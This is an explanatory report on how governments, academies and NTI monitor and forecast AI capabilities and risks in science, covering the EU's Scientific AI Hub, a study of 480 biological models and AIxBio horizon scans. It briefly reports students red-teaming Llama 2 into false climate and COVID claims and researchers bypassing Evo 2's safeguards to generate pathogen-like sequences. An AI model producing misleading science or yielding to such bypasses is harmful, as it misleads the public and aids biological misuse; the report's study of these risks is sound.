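# Monitoring and foresight of AI capabilities and risks in science

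## What monitoring and foresight mean for AI in science

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search literature, write code, analyse data, predict the shapes of molecules and draft papers. Monitoring and foresight are ways to track what AI systems can do in research and the risks they bring. Governments, funders, universities, journals, companies and civil society groups all do some of this work, usually because they have to write rules or allocate money.

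Rules on the use of AI in science are hard to write because AI's abilities change while the rules are being drafted. A funder may need six months to decide whether applicants can draft proposals with AI, a university may need a year to agree a policy for its laboratories, and a ministry often needs longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that the best systems can finish alone in about half of their attempts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives METR's figures as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. These figures cover software tasks rather than laboratory science, and a 50% success rate is a low bar. Still, a policy drafted for the systems of early 2024 and adopted two years later would have regulated tools that few researchers still used.

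The office had the same difficulty. In 2023, its staff built a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. They published the scenarios in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

### The basic terms

Monitoring means measuring the same things repeatedly to detect change. A good example is the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a recurring contest. Teams predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins from their chemical sequence, and the organisers compare the predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, described it at a 2024 forum of British and American scientists, summarised in the National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research*. Because the task stayed comparable, successive contests showed how fast AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, was improving.

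Forecasting means estimating how likely a particular outcome is by a particular date. A forecaster might estimate the probability that an AI system will design a working enzyme without human help before 2029, and anyone could check on that date whether it had happened.

Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures, meant to prepare decisions rather than predict one outcome. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, contrasts it with forecasting models, which project past trends using a fixed view of how the system works and so become less reliable as the world changes. For the office's 2023 scenarios, the team picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five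 most diverse and informative. The office gave no probabilities for these scenarios, either in the original set or in the update. In research policy, SAPEA, a network of European academies, ran a foresight workshop in October 2023 that led to its report *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*. A European proposal for a permanent monitoring hub would add repeated measurement, which a workshop cannot supply.

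Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025) repeats the official British definition, under which scanners look beyond the parliamentary term of up to five years. That is far ahead for AI, since the office's own scenarios lasted about three years. In an early example from research, scientists at a Royal Society workshop in October 2023 looked for AI safety risks across their disciplines.

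Technology assessment is a structured study of what one technology does, who uses it, what effects it is likely to have and what policymakers could do about them. *Science in the Age of AI* (2024), a report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, fits this description. More than 100 researchers contributed, and the Society drew on interviews with its Fellows, a patent analysis, a literature review and several workshops. Such an assessment goes deeper than a scan, but it describes the technology at one moment and starts to go out of date once it is published.

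### The Delphi method

Several of these activities rest on expert judgement, and experts in a meeting influence one another for bad reasons as well as good ones. For example, a senior professor speaks first and the others agree. The standard remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously over repeated rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented it in the 1950s for a military problem, according to the OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method*.

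1. A facilitator fixes the questions, definitions and rating scales, and recruits a panel.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The other panellists do not learn who gave which answer.
3. The facilitator compiles the answers, typically as an average and a spread, together with a summary of the reasons.
4. The experts read this summary and answer again. They can move towards the group, or hold their position and explain why.
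5. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out, and then reports the final spread as well as the average.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. One risk was that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. On average, the experts gave this a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards.

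The estimates are less precise than their decimal points suggest. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisational-scale damage to things like democratic norms. A cyberattack could plausibly cause losses that large without killing anybody, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had quite different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across their 10% reference line. The confidence interval covers variation among panellists but cannot correct for an error that most of them share.

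The organisers of a policy Delphi look for the questions that divide the panel rather than for agreement, and ask what is desirable and feasible as well as what is likely. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one on European AI governance with 29 experts and two rounds. It also shows two practical weaknesses, which are that people drop out and the work is slow. Eight academics in AI governance, law and ethics answered the first round and six the second. The rounds took place in mid-2024, and the paper appeared in December 2025. Some researchers have tried to save time by having language models play the panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Mueller and colleagues in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and leaned towards the positive, a bias that could lead a study to understate risks.

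### Capability, use and harm

Tracking AI in science can mean tracking capability, use or harm. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Use is what researchers do with it. Harm is the resulting damage, which depends on safeguards and human choices as well as the technology.

Capability is the easiest to measure. Testers usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare the AI's score with an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same test. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers then need a harder one. A high score also doesn't show how much the system would help someone working in a lab, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

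Evidence about AI's capability, adoption or harm is weak evidence about the other two. The Royal Society found that China accounts for about 62% of patents on AI for science. This figure indicates who is investing, but a patent does not prove that the tool works well or that any laboratory has adopted it. Harm can also grow while capability stalls. In Open Frontier, one of the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, technical progress slows but AI still causes significant disruption, because many people adopt it and the damage is hard to contain with security measures.

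### Two families of risk

One group of risks comes from the misuse of scientific knowledge. Much research is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used for good or harm. A model that helps chemists find a safer drug may also help someone find a poison. Such misuse is rare and its perpetrators hide it, so monitors have few cases to count and must rely on capability tests, experiments and expert judgement.

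The other family is harm to science itself, which takes at least four forms. Errors spread when researchers trust results they cannot explain or reproduce. Fabrication becomes easier when a model can produce plausible data, text or images. Reviewers are overloaded when papers and proposals arrive faster than they can check them. The fourth and least visible form is a narrowing of inquiry. The International Science Council's *Critical Issues for the Uptake of AI in Science*, based on a review of over 300 publications, raises the worry that funders will favour projects that use AI and close off fields that do not. It also raises the worry that AI systems used to assess proposals will reproduce old biases because they learn from existing material. These harms are spread thinly over very many papers and decisions, but much of the evidence is public, so it can be sampled and counted.

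Remedies for different risks can conflict. The Royal Society wants AI-based research to follow open science practices, with shared data, code and methods, so that others can catch errors. It also accepts that openness can make misuse easier, and points to "gradual" release, in which developers publish models with guidance and guardrails. A ministry that tracked only one type of risk would probably misjudge the balance between openness and preventing misuse.

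### Who knows what

Stakeholders are the groups that make, use, fund, regulate or are affected by AI in research. Each has information the others lack and would prefer some findings to others.

| Stakeholder | What it knows that others do not | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Test results before release, training data, records of how customers use the models | Sales and reputation; a finding of danger can delay a product |
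| Researchers who use AI | Where the tools fail in daily work, and which laboratory steps are hard to learn from text | Faster work, publications and grants, with few new restrictions |
| Funders and universities | What applicants propose, what training staff have, which misconduct cases are open | Sound use of money, and no scandal |
| Journals | Rejected submissions, reviewers' reports, suspected fabrication | Trust in what they publish, and for many of them income from publishing more |
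| Governments and regulators | Intelligence about hostile groups, and which legal powers are available | Public safety, but also economic growth |
| Civil society and affected communities | Harms that appear outside the laboratory, and who is missing from the data | Protection, and a say in the rules |

The incentives are not well aligned. Saeri and colleagues questioned a panel about AI risks in general. The panel judged users and the wider public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers also hold much of the best evidence about capability, so a monitoring scheme that leaves them out will have little information about unreleased systems. But if a scheme depends on developers' goodwill, the people running it may hesitate to publish bad news. Evidence from people with an interest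 in the result can still be useful if they disclose that interest. Saeri and colleagues disclose that an Australian bank paid for their study and reviewed its design.

### Why research is an unusual setting

Most public discussion of AI concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers build for many tasks. Laboratories also use specialised models. Biological AI tools such as AlphaFold, for example, are trained on biological data to do tasks like predicting or designing proteins. Monitoring that tested only chatbots would miss these tools.

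A second peculiarity is tacit skill. Experimenters know things they have never written down, such as how a healthy cell culture looks or when a reaction is going wrong. A model can therefore answer every question in a written exam and still leave a novice unable to do the experiment. This gap may shrink if robots do more of the manual work. Andy Cooper of the University of Liverpool told the 2024 forum about a mobile robotic chemist that carries out research autonomously.

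Scientists also routinely publish their work. The Materials Project at Berkeley provides free, curated data on materials, and Kristin Persson told the same forum that on average five papers a day cite it. AlphaFold was built on decades of public protein data. This openness lets monitors read the papers and test the tools, but it also helps anyone who wants to adapt a tool for harmful purposes.

Other laboratories may take years to validate a result by repeating the experiment, and the Royal Society found that missing documentation, restricted code and data, and limited computing power make AI-based studies particularly hard to check. By the time researchers know whether one year's AI-assisted results were sound, they will be using different systems.

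### The Royal Society workshop of October 2023

The Royal Society held an early workshop on AI risks in science in London in the last week of October 2023, days before the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The notice for *Science x AI Safety* (2023) describes an invitation-only horizon-scanning workshop across scientific disciplines, in partnership with the UK's science and technology ministry. A participant from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy shared a table with the minister for AI and the head of the main public research funder "to imagine the risks AI could pose to science".

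Smith (2023), then the Society's president, recounted that the delegates identified near-term risks and considered how likely each was. In the afternoon, postgraduate students in health and climate science red-teamed Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model, deliberately attacking it to find its weak points. Within a few hours they got it to produce false and misleading scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19. This was useful evidence of capability, but it did not measure uplift, since a climate science student can invent a plausible falsehood unaided.

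It is difficult to establish how much the workshop changed. In the chair's statement from Bletchley, the UK government credited the Royal Society's discussions in the same sentence as those of three other bodies. Ministers attended most of the 24 preparatory events. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of those events, makes clear that participants did not have to give evidence for their claims and that the organisers did not test for a shared position. Participants did call for a single assessment of the world's evidence, at a time when ministers already had to act without one. The workshop also informed *Science in the Age of AI*, in which the Royal Society observed that public debate had still not settled how scientists should help monitor risks in their own fields. It recommended that funders and universities train scientists in horizon scanning and red teaming, and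 pay for lists of AI risks specific to each discipline, starting with sensitive disciplines such as chemistry and biology.

Five questions can be used to compare the workshop with any other scheme for tracking AI in science.

- Who convenes it? Here a national academy and a ministry did, which gave the event standing among scientists and a direct route to government.
- Who takes part? The organisers invited senior scientists, ministers and technology experts, and brought in students for the exercise. An invitation list decides in advance whose knowledge reaches the room.
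- How often does it happen? This was a single day. One scan can turn up a risk, but only a repeat can show whether the risk is growing.
- With what access? The students attacked a model that anyone could download. To examine a model before its release, they would have needed the developer's cooperation.
- Which decision does it feed? The workshop fed the Bletchley summit within days, and the Society's own recommendations the following year.

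## The European Union's hub for tracking AI in science

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then a senior member of the European Commission, asked the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how the EU could speed up the responsible use of AI in science. The seven advisors answered in March 2024 with an opinion that has the same title as SAPEA's workshop report. In recommendation 1.3, they called for an EU node that would continuously monitor AI developments and policies on using AI in research. Its staff would assess what AI could add to research and the threats and risks it brings. The advisors wanted researchers and developers to help design the node, and named foresight, horizon scanning and technology assessment as its methods.

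In the opinion, the advisors also asked for a publicly funded institute for research with AI, spread over several sites, alongside a council for AI in science. They also wanted tools for assessing, monitoring and reporting misuse, such as bioweapons, fraud and deepfakes. In October 2025 the Commission adopted something close to the proposed institute, but it gave the monitoring node a narrower role and made no commitment on the misuse tools.

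### The academies' foresight workshop

Before the advisors wrote their opinion, SAPEA held its foresight workshop in Brussels on 26–27 October 2023. Participants considered what AI could do for scientific productivity by 2035, and what benefits, incentives and challenges would come with it. The School of International Futures, a foresight organisation, designed and ran the workshop. SAPEA asked the academies for nominations in July, added names from desk research and partner bodies, and finalised the list of participants in early October. The 27 chosen covered fields including AI governance, health, the humanities, cybersecurity and defence, and about three in five were early- or mid-career researchers. They declared their interests in advance, and printed copies of the declarations were available at the venue.

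Participants first used a stack of found postcards as prompts for discussing neglected topics. They narrowed their ideas to nine topics and then to five themes, with one group for each. Each group drew a futures wheel, which has a change at the centre, its direct effects around it and the effects of those effects further out. They then asked how a few of these effects might combine, a light version of cross-impact analysis. Each group used the result to make a popular science magazine cover depicting 2035. On the second morning, they compared that picture with the present and asked what would have to happen in between. In the open session that followed, participants chose their own subjects.

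In one story from the workshop, robots do all the science and publish their own papers, and a human committee tries a robot for plagiarism. Participants also listed policy options, such as watermarks for AI-made work, certificates for training data and research grants that last for decades. In the open session they sketched a "BRAIN Institute", with a central site and satellites across Europe, which looks a lot like the institute the advisors later proposed. The options did not include a monitoring body, although participants said that somebody should watch for adverse effects as access to AI widened.

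The participants thought AI was unlikely to produce genuinely new ideas, such as new mathematical theorems, by 2035. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The participants' assumption mattered because they reserved curiosity and creativity for people when they described what scientists would still do in 2035. The organisers had said they were not trying to predict the future, and a foresight exercise can be useful despite a wrong assumption, but a two-day workshop ends before anyone can see that such an assumption has failed. This is probably the best practical argument for the permanent node.

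### What the Commission kept and what it dropped

*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (European Commission, 2025) focuses mainly on the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that pools computing power, data, researchers and funding. The Commission gave the RAISE pilot €108 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and promised it an academic advisory board.

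The European Commission split monitoring into two parts. The first is a hub at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, to monitor and evaluate AI models used in strategic research. The hub is supposed to work closely with the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The second is a set of indicators of AI uptake among scientists, due in 2026. The Commission credits this idea to a different source, the 2024 Heitor report on European research funding. It also promised to report on the whole strategy's progress by the end of 2027.

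The Commission calls the hub the "JRC Scientific AI Hub" in the main text, but an "AI Evaluation Hub", due in 2027, in the annex, which gives the deadlines. The difference matters because an evaluation hub would need staff to run and score models, whereas a scientific AI hub could be a website with studies on it. The description of the work doesn't make clear which is planned, since it "may include" an assessment of existing scientific models and "possibly" new European metrics for performance and trustworthiness. If the hub opens on schedule, the Commission will also have to report on the strategy that year.

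The Commission left out several parts of recommendation 1.3. It did not task the hub with foresight, horizon scanning or tracking threats, and it did not commit to designing the hub with researchers and developers. It acknowledges that biological AI models have dual-use potential and that the risk of misuse is growing. It also calls for special mitigation measures, but the action plan contains none. In a footnote, the Commission refers providers of general-purpose models to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to its accompanying guidance.

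### The hub in 2026

By March 2026 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) had a website called the Scientific AI Hub. Its description of the hub was still titled *About AI Watch*, after an earlier JRC service that followed AI in Europe. According to that page, the hub's teams track AI in science, healthcare, public administration and other sectors, assess risks and opportunities, and develop studies and reporting methods. This is wider than the Commission's plan because it extends well beyond science, and it restores the assessment of risk. But the JRC mentions no programme for testing models and no schedule for repeating its measurements. Without repeated measurements, the hub would be publishing assessments rather than monitoring.

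The centre calls its work independent, but the Joint Research Centre's *AI in Science*, another page of the hub, explains that its analysis informed the Commission's strategy and is helping to implement it. The staff who track AI in science therefore work for the institution whose policy they may have to criticise, and they helped to shape that policy. However, they have a direct route to the officials who write the rules, which an outside body would struggle to get. Readers can judge from the centre's output whether it will publish unwelcome findings, and in 2026 it published a study that is fairly blunt about European policy.

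### A study of 480 biological AI models

The Joint Research Centre's news page presents *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) as research on the capabilities, infrastructure needs and real-world readiness of 480 biological AI models. The team took 383 models from a public dataset kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and extracted 130 from five review articles. Thirty-three of the 130 were already in the Epoch dataset, which allowed the team to cross-check some entries. The other 97 brought the total to 480.

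Epoch's dataset records each model's tasks, training data, design, computing needs and accessibility. Protein engineering and small-molecule design together made up about half of the database. The dataset favours models that have had an impact, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* mentions prestigious journals, prominent research groups and high citation counts as signs of this. This is a sensible way to find the models that shaped the field, but it will tend to miss obscure tools with worrying abilities, which a monitor would also want to know about. Secret commercial models are absent too. Because the study covers models trained on molecular and cellular data, it also mostly leaves out general-purpose models, which biologists use as well.

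To judge how far the technology had come, Ruiz Serra and colleagues put two scales side by side. The first, adapted from work on protein design, has three grades of maturity within a scientific field:

- *nascent*, for a proof of concept on a computer
- *advanced*, for a tool validated in experiments
- *mature*, for a tool ready for production.

The second scale is the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA devised for space projects and EU research funders now use routinely. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been proven in real operation. At level 4 a technology works in the laboratory, and at level 6 its developers have demonstrated it in a relevant environment. A system with several components has the same level as its least ready component.

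| System | What it does | Maturity in its field | TRL | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 | Predict protein structures | Mature | 5–6 | Routine in research, but not formally qualified for regulated use |
| ProteinGAN | Designs enzymes | Mature | 6–7 | Enzymes worked in industrial validation |
| Biomatter's platform | Designs enzymes for customers | Mature | 7–8 | Commercial contracts with large companies |
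| RFdiffusion and ESM3 | Design new proteins | Advanced | 4–5 | Good experimental success rates, mostly outside living organisms |
| DeepCRISPR and DeepHF | Predict the activity and errors of gene-editing guides | Advanced | 3–4 | Strong on benchmarks, no validation in clinics |
| OpenCRISPR-1 | Is itself an AI-generated gene editor | Nascent | 2–3 | Works in human cells, no clinical use |

The two scales often give conflicting ratings, which Ruiz Serra and colleagues call the maturity paradox. AlphaFold is their main example. Its makers won a Nobel Prize, and the Commission estimates that two million researchers use it, yet it is in the middle of the readiness scale because no regulator has formally accepted its predictions as a certified part of a drug application.

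These ratings deserve less confidence than one might expect from the number 480. The team rated eight groups of models and four industrial platforms, and describes the ratings as expert judgement, indicative rather than definitive. Some don't seem to fit the definitions. OpenCRISPR-1 is rated nascent, the grade for computational proof of concept, although it has worked in human cells. The team also says that industrial platforms consistently rank one level above the models they contain. That is true for enzyme design, but OpenCRISPR-1 has the same rating in both lists.

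A more basic problem with the paradox is that a readiness level depends on the environment in which the technology is meant to be used, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues mainly had clinics and drug development in mind. Laboratories have used AlphaFold for years to get a first guess at a protein's shape, and for that purpose it would arguably score 9. The gap is real for medicine but may be much smaller for research, which the hub is meant to cover.

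### What the study found

Progress has been fastest where biologists had already built large, orderly collections of data. Protein models dominate, while models of single cells and metabolism lag behind. Most models predict properties of existing molecules, and fewer generate new ones. The training data come from more than 100 specialised repositories that don't work together well.

AI now generates much of this data. The team examined the training sources of 134 models and found that ten had been trained on AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures. If AlphaFold is systematically wrong about some family of proteins, those ten models may have learned the same errors, and a scientist who compares two of them could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

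The team found less openness than biology's reputation for sharing would suggest. Only 15.1% of the models in the Epoch dataset had both unrestricted weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and open training code. For 47.3% there was no information on either. The detailed results show that this group is largely an "unknown" category and that definitely closed systems account for 7.6%, although Ruiz Serra and colleagues write in their summary that nearly half of the models disclose neither weights nor code, which could be read as deliberate withholding. Companies working alone released training code for 17% of their models, a lower share than any other group, but their access terms were also recorded more often.

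The Commission writes in its strategy that private actors outside the EU build most of the leading biological models, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that academic groups developed 85% of the models in their survey and companies 38%, with some overlap. These statements can both be true if companies build fewer models but the best ones, or if they keep many of their models secret. American institutions contributed to 200 models, Chinese ones to 121 and EU ones to 69, and the Technical University of Munich was the only EU institution among the 20 most active developers. The team blames poor coordination for Europe's position. Computing power was not the obstacle, since Europe's public supercomputers could in principle train the largest models in the survey.

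The team also tested one model, Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from across the tree of life. They measured how well it predicted more than 8 million DNA sequences from 150 species. It did better on primates and plants than on fungi and archaea, a group of single-celled microbes. This is probably because its training data covered some branches of life better than others, though some genomes may simply be easier to predict. Biologists who work on soil fungi would find this result useful, and they could not have learned it from a list of published models. If the hub repeated such tests on each new model, it would come close to the continuous monitoring that the advisors had in mind.

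### From benchmark scores to readiness for use

Developers improve what a benchmark rewards, which may not be what a user needs. AlphaFold2, for instance, did extremely well in the CASP contest, but it returns a single fixed structure, while real proteins bend and change shape when they bind to other molecules. It performs poorly on proteins that switch between folds and those with no stable shape. AlphaFold3 and a similar model, Boltz-1, sometimes get the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms in a drug molecule wrong. As a result, a chemist screening thousands of candidate drugs could discard a good one.

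Benchmarks can also overstate a model's performance when the test proteins resemble those in its training data. Ruiz Serra and colleagues mention MULTI-evolve, a system for improving proteins, whose developers reported that it cut the work from months to weeks. An independent commentary later found that MULTI-evolve's predictions on unseen data were no better than adding up the effects of individual mutations.

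The remedy is slow and expensive. Developers would have to define what the model is for, test it on new cases as they arrive, get other laboratories to repeat the tests, and keep checking it after release. Few have a reason to do so. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that researchers in this field cite preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, about as often as journal articles, so releasing a model quickly earns roughly as much credit as checking it first. Regulators don't require this work either, because EU medical device law applies only once somebody markets a product for a medical purpose. None of the systems in the survey had been through a full readiness assessment. The team also concludes that EU laws, including the AI Act, presuppose methods for evaluating these models that nobody has developed.

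An AI tool's readiness for clinical or industrial use is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Evo 2 has passed no integrated assessment for either use, but researchers have already bypassed its safeguards and made it generate sequences resembling dangerous human pathogens, even though its developers had withheld some data from training as a precaution. Generating a sequence is still far from making a working pathogen, but someone planning harm does not need a medical licence or a reliable product. Ranking tools by their potential for misuse therefore requires a separate scoring exercise with different questions.

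### What uptake indicators can reveal

The Commission's planned indicators include scientific publications that use AI, important foundation models (large models that others adapt for many tasks) in selected disciplines, the datasets that make these models possible, skills, and start-ups. The Commission wants to use them to adjust policies and investments in time. They should show whether European scientists are catching up and whether, for example, chemists are adopting AI faster than historians.

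Some of them could also expose harm to science. The Commission intends to record how foundation models are connected. If work in five disciplines relied on one model or dataset, an error in it could spread through all five, and this record would show where to look. Publication counts by topic might reveal that research is concentrating on questions with plenty of data. The 480-model study found such a concentration around proteins using little more than a careful inventory.

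An uptake indicator would usually move in the wrong direction, because it counts a paper with invented references as a publication using AI, just as it counts a sound one. The Commission acknowledges in its strategy that fabricated citations, unverified text and plagiarism have become more common with generative AI. It plans to keep updating its guidelines for researchers but proposes no way to measure whether these problems are shrinking. To find out, the hub would need to count retractions and corrections, or check a sample of papers each year.

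Misuse is even harder to track. A rise in the number of biological models is evidence that more people can do more things, but it is very little evidence of whether any of them intends harm. The advisors' reporting tools might have revealed some incidents, at least the less serious ones. The Commission's list of indicators is open-ended, so the Commission could still add figures on errors, incidents or safeguards without changing the strategy.

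### The AI Act's exemption for research

Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, because lawmakers wanted to avoid hindering research. Without the exemption, a doctoral student who trained a model to classify galaxies might have to work out which obligations applied to it.

The AI Act's exemption for research models leaves regulators with less information. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation and share information with regulators. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, report on its security and reduce the risks. The Act requires none of this from developers of exempt research models, so anyone who wants to know what such a model can do depends on what its developers choose to publish. For nearly half of the Epoch models,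 even the terms of access were unknown.

The Commission describes the hub's task using the phrase "scientific AI models" and cites Article 2(6) in a footnote. It has apparently asked the JRC to monitor exactly the models that the law exempts. This division of labour makes sense, but the strategy gives the hub no power to request test results or inspect models. The JRC's researchers had to start from an outside organisation's public database.

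It is also unclear where the exemption ends. A university group might train a protein model for its own research, then found a company and sell access to it. The Commission planned to examine how the exemption applies to such spin-offs by the end of 2025. A second gap affects models that are commercial from the start. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the guidance on general-purpose models seems to cover mainly language models, so the most dangerous biological models could escape oversight even without the research exemption.

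Funders could get some of the missing information by making documentation a condition of their grants, without any change in the law. Ruiz Serra and colleagues favour clear expectations on openness for publicly funded research, but they don't want everything published. A developer can describe a model's training and test results in full while restricting access to its weights or to sensitive data. But the EU has limited leverage, because about 90% of public research funding in the EU is national and most leading developers are outside the EU.

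### Objections and the Commission's case

The main objection to the strategy is that the Commission treats AI in science largely as a race. Its goals are adoption, investment and talent, and it asked the hub to evaluate models but not to look for threats. A second objection is that the Commission, which wants to double its yearly investment in AI for science by 2028, may commit most of that money before the hub produces a second round of measurements. If the first round reveals a problem, such as widespread reliance on a flawed model, changing course will be more expensive.

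The Commission bases its case on Europe's weak position. European researchers led the world in publications using AI until 2017, but Chinese and American researchers have since overtaken them. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% for the United States. If European scientists come to depend on foreign models they can't inspect, they will struggle to judge the risks of those models, so building capacity is partly a safety measure. The Commission also cites a survey in which 63% of researchers named a lack of guidelines as an obstacle to using AI, which suggests that clear guidance would help both adoption and good practice. It already reviews the ethics of the projects it funds and is asking its ethics advisory group for an opinion on AI in science.

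This is a good defence of the exemption and the spending, because applying the full AI Act to every laboratory's model would burden many harmless projects, and most of the dangerous ones might be outside the EU. It is a weaker defence of leaving threats out of the hub's task, because monitoring places no duties on researchers and costs little compared with a €108 million pilot. The JRC has already listed risk assessment among the hub's activities, so the Commission could restore that part of recommendation 1.3 by giving the hub a fixed schedule and the staff to test models.

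## Half-yearly horizon scans of AI in the life sciences

In biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) does some of the horizon scanning and threat tracking that the European Commission left out of its hub's task. NTI is an American non-profit that tries to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In 2026 it published two horizon scans of "AIxBio", common shorthand for AI combined with the life sciences. New AI models made part of the second scan outdated before it was finished, so the series is a good test of how well interviews can keep up with a field that changes every month.

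### How NTI makes a scan

According to *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI's introduction to the series, NTI publishes an edition every six months and looks about three years ahead. Nikki Teran, who runs the firm Emerging Technology Solutions, wrote both editions. The scans draw on published work, including preprints, model evaluations and company disclosures, and on interviews with about 10 to 20 experts in universities, industry and policy. Each time, NTI invites new experts and asks back earlier ones, who can say what has changed since their last interview.

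A working group of the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI first convened in 2024, comments on the draft and points out gaps. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes a membership of more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts, from organizations including Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Tianjin University.

NTI writes for policymakers, biosecurity researchers who design safeguards, and the companies and laboratories that build the tools. News of a capability often appears in a model release or product launch before any journal article, and the scans gather this news in one place.

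Horizon scans can show legislators the weaknesses of a safeguard they are considering. In February 2026, two US senators proposed a bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers. Screening compares each order with known dangerous sequences. The Spring edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports analysts' warning that an AI design tool might produce something that works like a known threat but has an unfamiliar sequence, which the screen would miss. Current proposals therefore recommend exploring screens that predict what a sequence does.

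Some specialists would object to the name "horizon scan". *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, criticizes many studies called horizon scans for gathering only near-term information. That criticism would apply to much of NTI's work, which looks 6 to 18 months ahead. But near-term expectations have the advantage that readers can soon check them.

### What the experts expected, and what happened

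The first edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), draws on interviews with 21 experts in late 2025. It gives expectations for the next 6 to 18 months and for two to five years. The nearer window runs from about mid-2026 to mid-2027, counting from the interviews, so developments expected in that window that have not happened yet may still happen.

Most of the evidence in the table comes from the Spring edition. The evidence on how many protein designs work comes from *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an October 2026 War on the Rocks article by a bioengineering researcher.

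| Winter expectation | Window | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents get much better at using biological software, especially for data analysis | 6–18 months | Largely met by April; coding agents could run such analyses from high-level instructions |
| New protein and genome models produce designs that need less laboratory testing | 6–18 months | Met for proteins that bind a target, since more designs now work; genome models still struggled with cases unlike their training data |
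| Tools for designing binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) spread | 6–18 months | Probably met; more companies sell design services online |
| Closed-loop systems plan an experiment, read the result and plan the next | 6–18 months | Met in one large case; GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the company Ginkgo Bioworks |
| Laboratories move towards rooms that need no people | 6–18 months | Little sign by April; remotely operated "cloud labs" automated single workflows and could not switch flexibly between tasks |
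| Commercial tools gain plain-language interfaces | 6–18 months | Met, though sometimes only for approved users |
| Language models run biological workflows as well as experts or better | 2–5 years | Early signs in data analysis; Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that had defeated a panel of experts |

This record is weaker than it looks. Most of the expectations are only that something will improve or spread, and hardly anyone in the field expected the opposite. The one expectation with a demanding end point, a laboratory without people, is the furthest behind. Some of the progress also happened before the forecast was published. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, in December 2025, and NTI did not publish the Winter edition until March 2026.

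A checker could also count the same success twice. The Winter edition describes how the team behind Evo, a genome model, generated 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, from November 2026, reports an August announcement of 16 working viruses designed with Evo, apparently the same ones.

The experts made a safe prediction for the 6 to 18 months after the Spring edition, that language models, biological design tools and agents would improve steadily. Teran left open whether the DNA bill would advance. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. In November, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hindustan Times reported.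 This partly answers the Winter edition's question of whether voluntary action by companies could keep pace with the technology. The companies are willing to pay, but it is too early to say whether the work will be effective.

The Spring edition's main concern for the period two to five years out is a cycle in which a model designs molecules, a laboratory tests them and the results retrain the model. The gains could compound and be hard to reverse. However, Teran (2026), in a summary written after the mid-May US–China summit, lists closed-loop systems with compounding gains among the things to expect "in the coming months". NTI's headline for the summary refers to accelerating capabilities, although the experts had described a period of refinement. NTI has campaigned for DNA screening for years and has an interest in conveying urgency. A minister who read only the summary would probably be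 more alarmed than the people interviewed.

### The models of April 2026

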